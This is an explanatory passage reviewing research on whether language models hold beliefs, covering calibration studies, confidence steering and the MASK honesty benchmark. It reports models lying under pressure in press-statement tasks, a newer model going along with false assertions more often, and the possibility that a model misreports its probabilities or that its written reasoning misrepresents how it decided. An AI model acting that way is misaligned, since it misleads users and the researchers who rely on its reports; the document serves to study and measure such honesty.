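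Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them turn out to have it. On average, the stated probability is exactly right. In separate conversations, the model decides whether to diagnose each patient:

| Model's decision | Patients | Number who are ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses heart disease | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Rules it out | 120 | 12 | 10% |

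Among patients to whom the model gives a 30% probability of illness, those it diagnoses are six times as likely to be ill as the rest. If 30% summed up everything the model had to go on, the diagnosed patients would be no more likely to be ill than the others, so the model must have used information that its stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues describe such models as ones that "know more than they say".

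The size of the gap depends on how much the model's decisions help an observer predict who is ill. Predicting a 0.3 probability of illness for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Predicting 0.6 for the patients the model diagnosed and 0.1 for the others gives 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15. Knowing the decisions therefore reduces the error by about 29%.

A model can pass the test without choosing well. It might choose partly at random, or weigh a missed illness far more heavily than a false alarm, but neither would help it separate the ill from the healthy among patients with the same stated probability. Yamin and colleagues must assume, however, that the model's preferences don't depend on the patient's details. A model that preferred to diagnose older people would fail, because older people are more often ill. The researchers would count this preference as part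 of what the model believes, since no observer could tell the difference.

The second condition matters because a model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would meet the first. As the stated probability rises, the model should move towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. The models could also decline to make a diagnosis, and it isn't obvious where that option ranks. Yamin and colleagues therefore checked whether the three options could be ranked so that the choices shifted steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose.

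They tried the test on four medical tasks, which concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and persistent crying in children. In all 16 combinations of task and model, the decisions carried some information that the stated probabilities lacked. Knowing the decisions reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model from Meta, and by 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They tested GPT-5 both with long reasoning and with hardly any. The decisions shifted in the right direction, or at least not clearly in the wrong one, in every combination except Llama on the fever task.

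The reduction varied widely between illnesses, which the averages don't show. For heart disease, it was 10% for GPT-5 with long reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1, close to the invented example. For diabetes, it was about 30% for Llama and almost zero for the others. So the discrepancies are small overall in the strongest of these models, but a hospital couldn't assume the same for a particular illness.

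A model could also pass the test and still misreport its probabilities. If it halved every probability before stating it, the stated figures would carry the same information as the originals, and the model would still be more likely to act when the stated figure was higher. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated enough model could deceive them. To detect the halving, researchers need decisions for which they know how high the probability should be before the model acts.

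### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on decisions of this kind, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result.

For each case, a model answered 16 questions in separate conversations. Three asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in sets that described the same choice in different ways. For example, a model might have to decide:

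- whether to screen a patient, given that it should do so if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
- whether to screen him, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person;
- whether to accept a bet that gains two points if he is ill and loses one if he isn't.

If the model's credence is *p*, the bet yields 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth accepting when *p* is at least one third. Someone who cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three questions.

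Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on a single hidden number, and that a higher number always made a "yes" more likely. For each new case, they estimated this number from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, or from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

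In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also began to act when their stated probability was close to the threshold in their instructions. A model that halved its probabilities before stating them would have seemed to act at half that threshold.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Such a model might put the chance of disease at 40%, screen the patient when told to screen at 33.3% or above, and then turn down the equivalent bet. This may be inconsistency, but a person who disliked gambling would do the same. In the experiments with games, people also often failed to choose the option that best fit their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, though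 not as exact probabilities.

A simple kidney-risk calculator with a few thresholds would do very well on the kidney questions, and hardly anyone would say it believed anything. The pattern's transfer to new subjects is more impressive. After fitting their formula to two areas, Smolin and Wilder could use it to predict the strongest models' decisions in the third, even when the choice was also described in a way they hadn't used in the fitting.

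The prompts may have made this easier by having the models write out their reasoning before answering. A capable model could then estimate a probability each time and compare it with the threshold. Its decisions would match its stated probability because it had done much the same calculation twice. An interpretationist wouldn't see this as a reason to deny that the model has beliefs, since people also work out answers when they need them.

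A model's reasoning also affects its answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning it had just written. This resembles Wolff and Folli's idea that people draw a fresh belief whenever they need one, but with a model, researchers can return to the same point and ask again. The result also raises the question of whether the trained model has the belief, or only the model in one particular conversation.

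### Changing a model's confidence

These experiments show that words and choices are consistent with each other, but not that the same inner state produces both. This is very hard to test in a person, but when a model's internal workings are open to inspection, researchers can alter the state and see how the model's words and choices change.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer while producing it, and by a rating it gave afterwards, when shown the question and its answer again. They then repeated the questions and gave the models the option not to answer.

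Both measures predicted which questions a model would decline, and each still helped when the researchers controlled for the other. The correlation between them was only 0.3 to 0.4. The rating was the worse predictor of whether an answer was right, but it still helped predict what the model would do.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it was not. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on new questions, to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined about 28% of the new questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the largest reduction in confidence they tested, and 7% when they raised its confidence.

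So a model's confidence affects what it does as well as what it reports. Kumaran and colleagues think both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, because a single number can predict behaviour well without matching any single thing inside the model. But it counts against treating a model's stated confidence as a complete account of the state it acts on.

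### Separating honesty from accuracy

These experiments gave the models no reason to misreport. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models that do have a reason. Earlier honesty tests often just counted correct answers, which gave more knowledgeable models higher scores. Ren and colleagues instead compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral versions of the same questions.

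Suppose a user asks a model to write a press statement for a campaign that wants to boast of a low poverty rate. The true US rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The model's statement and its neutral answer can combine in four ways:

| | Neutral answer: 11.4% | Neutral answer: 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Press statement gives 4%** | Accurate belief, but a lie | Inaccurate belief, honestly stated |
| **Press statement gives 11.4%** | Accurate belief, honestly stated | Inaccurate belief, and a lie that happens to be true |

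Ren and colleagues find the model's neutral answer by asking it a direct question three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two related ones. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter. A second language model sorts the replies, and its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' in 86% of the cases they checked.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power were much more accurate, but if anything they lied more.

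Some later models do far better. In September 2025, Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard gave Claude Sonnet 4 an honesty score of 95% when it reasoned before answering, while Mistral Medium 3 scored 43%. The top score was 96.1%, and it has risen only to 96.3% in a newer version, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which reproduces charts of test results for Claude models, Mythos Preview scored 95.4% in 2026 and Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. But Anthropic, which makes these models, reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often goes along with instructions to assert things that it "knows to be false".

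The honesty scores are also less impressive than they sound, because they count every case in which a model does not lie, including those where it avoids the question or has no consistent answer to contradict. Scale Labs estimates that such cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses. A model with a score of 96% may therefore have stated its belief in only 61–71% of cases. A model could also raise its score by becoming less consistent.

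### Whether unpressured answers are beliefs

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to mislead, as long as its answers to related questions agree. This resembles Kaplan's view that people believe what they would assert if they cared only about the truth. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which makes the definition more plausible for them.

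On the action view, the definition leaves out too much. Ren and colleagues explain belief with a practical example: a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will send a traveller there when he asks the way to the capital. But they check for belief by asking more factual questions. Smolin and Wilder's results partly fill this gap, because they show that in capable models a stated probability is a good guide to decisions. However, Smolin and Wilder didn't pressure their models to mislead, so we can't assume that a model would still act on its neutral answer while writing the press statement.

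The pressured statement and the neutral answer also come from separate conversations. A liar has to disbelieve what she says when she says it, but a model's answers can depend on what it has just written, so some apparent lies might be changes of mind. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o, in the same conversation, whether its last answer had been true. Its replies agreed with their verdict in 84% of cases. This is their best evidence that the model was asserting something it still took to be false, although the question may have led it to reconsider.

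Another reason some of the statements may not be lies is that the model may be speaking for someone else. A copywriter who praises a toothpaste speaks for the company, and a model that writes a press statement may likewise be speaking for the campaign. Ren and colleagues avoided obvious fiction and chose situations in which the text could mislead someone, but they didn't check separately whether the model intended to mislead. Readers of the press statement could still come to believe something false even if the model isn't asserting anything itself.

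Giving the model a decision to make while it is still under pressure would be a good way to settle some of these doubts. Suppose it writes that the poverty rate is 4%, and the same user then asks how many food parcels the campaign should order. If the model plans for a rate of 11.4%, it behaves like the tour guide who calls the bridge safe but takes the long way round. On nearly any view of belief, this would be better evidence of a lie than a neutral answer from another conversation.

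### Moorean sentences put to models

A model that never contradicted its own beliefs might still not understand how assertion and belief are connected. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested this understanding in 12 models with sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models mostly recognised that such sentences are odd. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

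The models also responded to whether the speaker was asserting anything. They accepted Robin's remark far more often when she was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models work out what Robin must have in mind. They described her evidence and beliefs in 12 situations and asked the models what she would say in each. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked which situation she might be in. If a model judges her words by thinking about what she would say, its answers to the two questions should match.

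The models' answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. Most models predicted that she would say it was not closed, following her belief rather than her evidence. This implies that she would not say, "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence first, many of the same models answered that she could well be in this situation. Reasoning made these mismatches more common. With reasoning on, the average share of situations that models accepted but should have ruled out ranged from 27% to 58% across model families.

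Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 pieces of the models' written reasoning, which suggest what the models were doing instead. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of cases by naming Moore's paradox or stating the rule that a sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence sensible, they usually found another reading of it. For instance, when Robin was reading her notes aloud, they took the first half of the sentence as a report of what was in the notes. None of them reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. When Robin had good evidence but a contrary feeling, Claude Haiku 5.5 always cited the rule and rejected her remark because of it about half the time, although Zheng and colleagues think the remark makes sense in that case.

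This looks like a rule the models learned from text about the paradox. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and larger models might do better. Zheng and colleagues also put the matching questions only to models. A philosophy student would probably name Moore too, and nobody knows how closely her answers about what Robin would say match her answers about what Robin had in mind.
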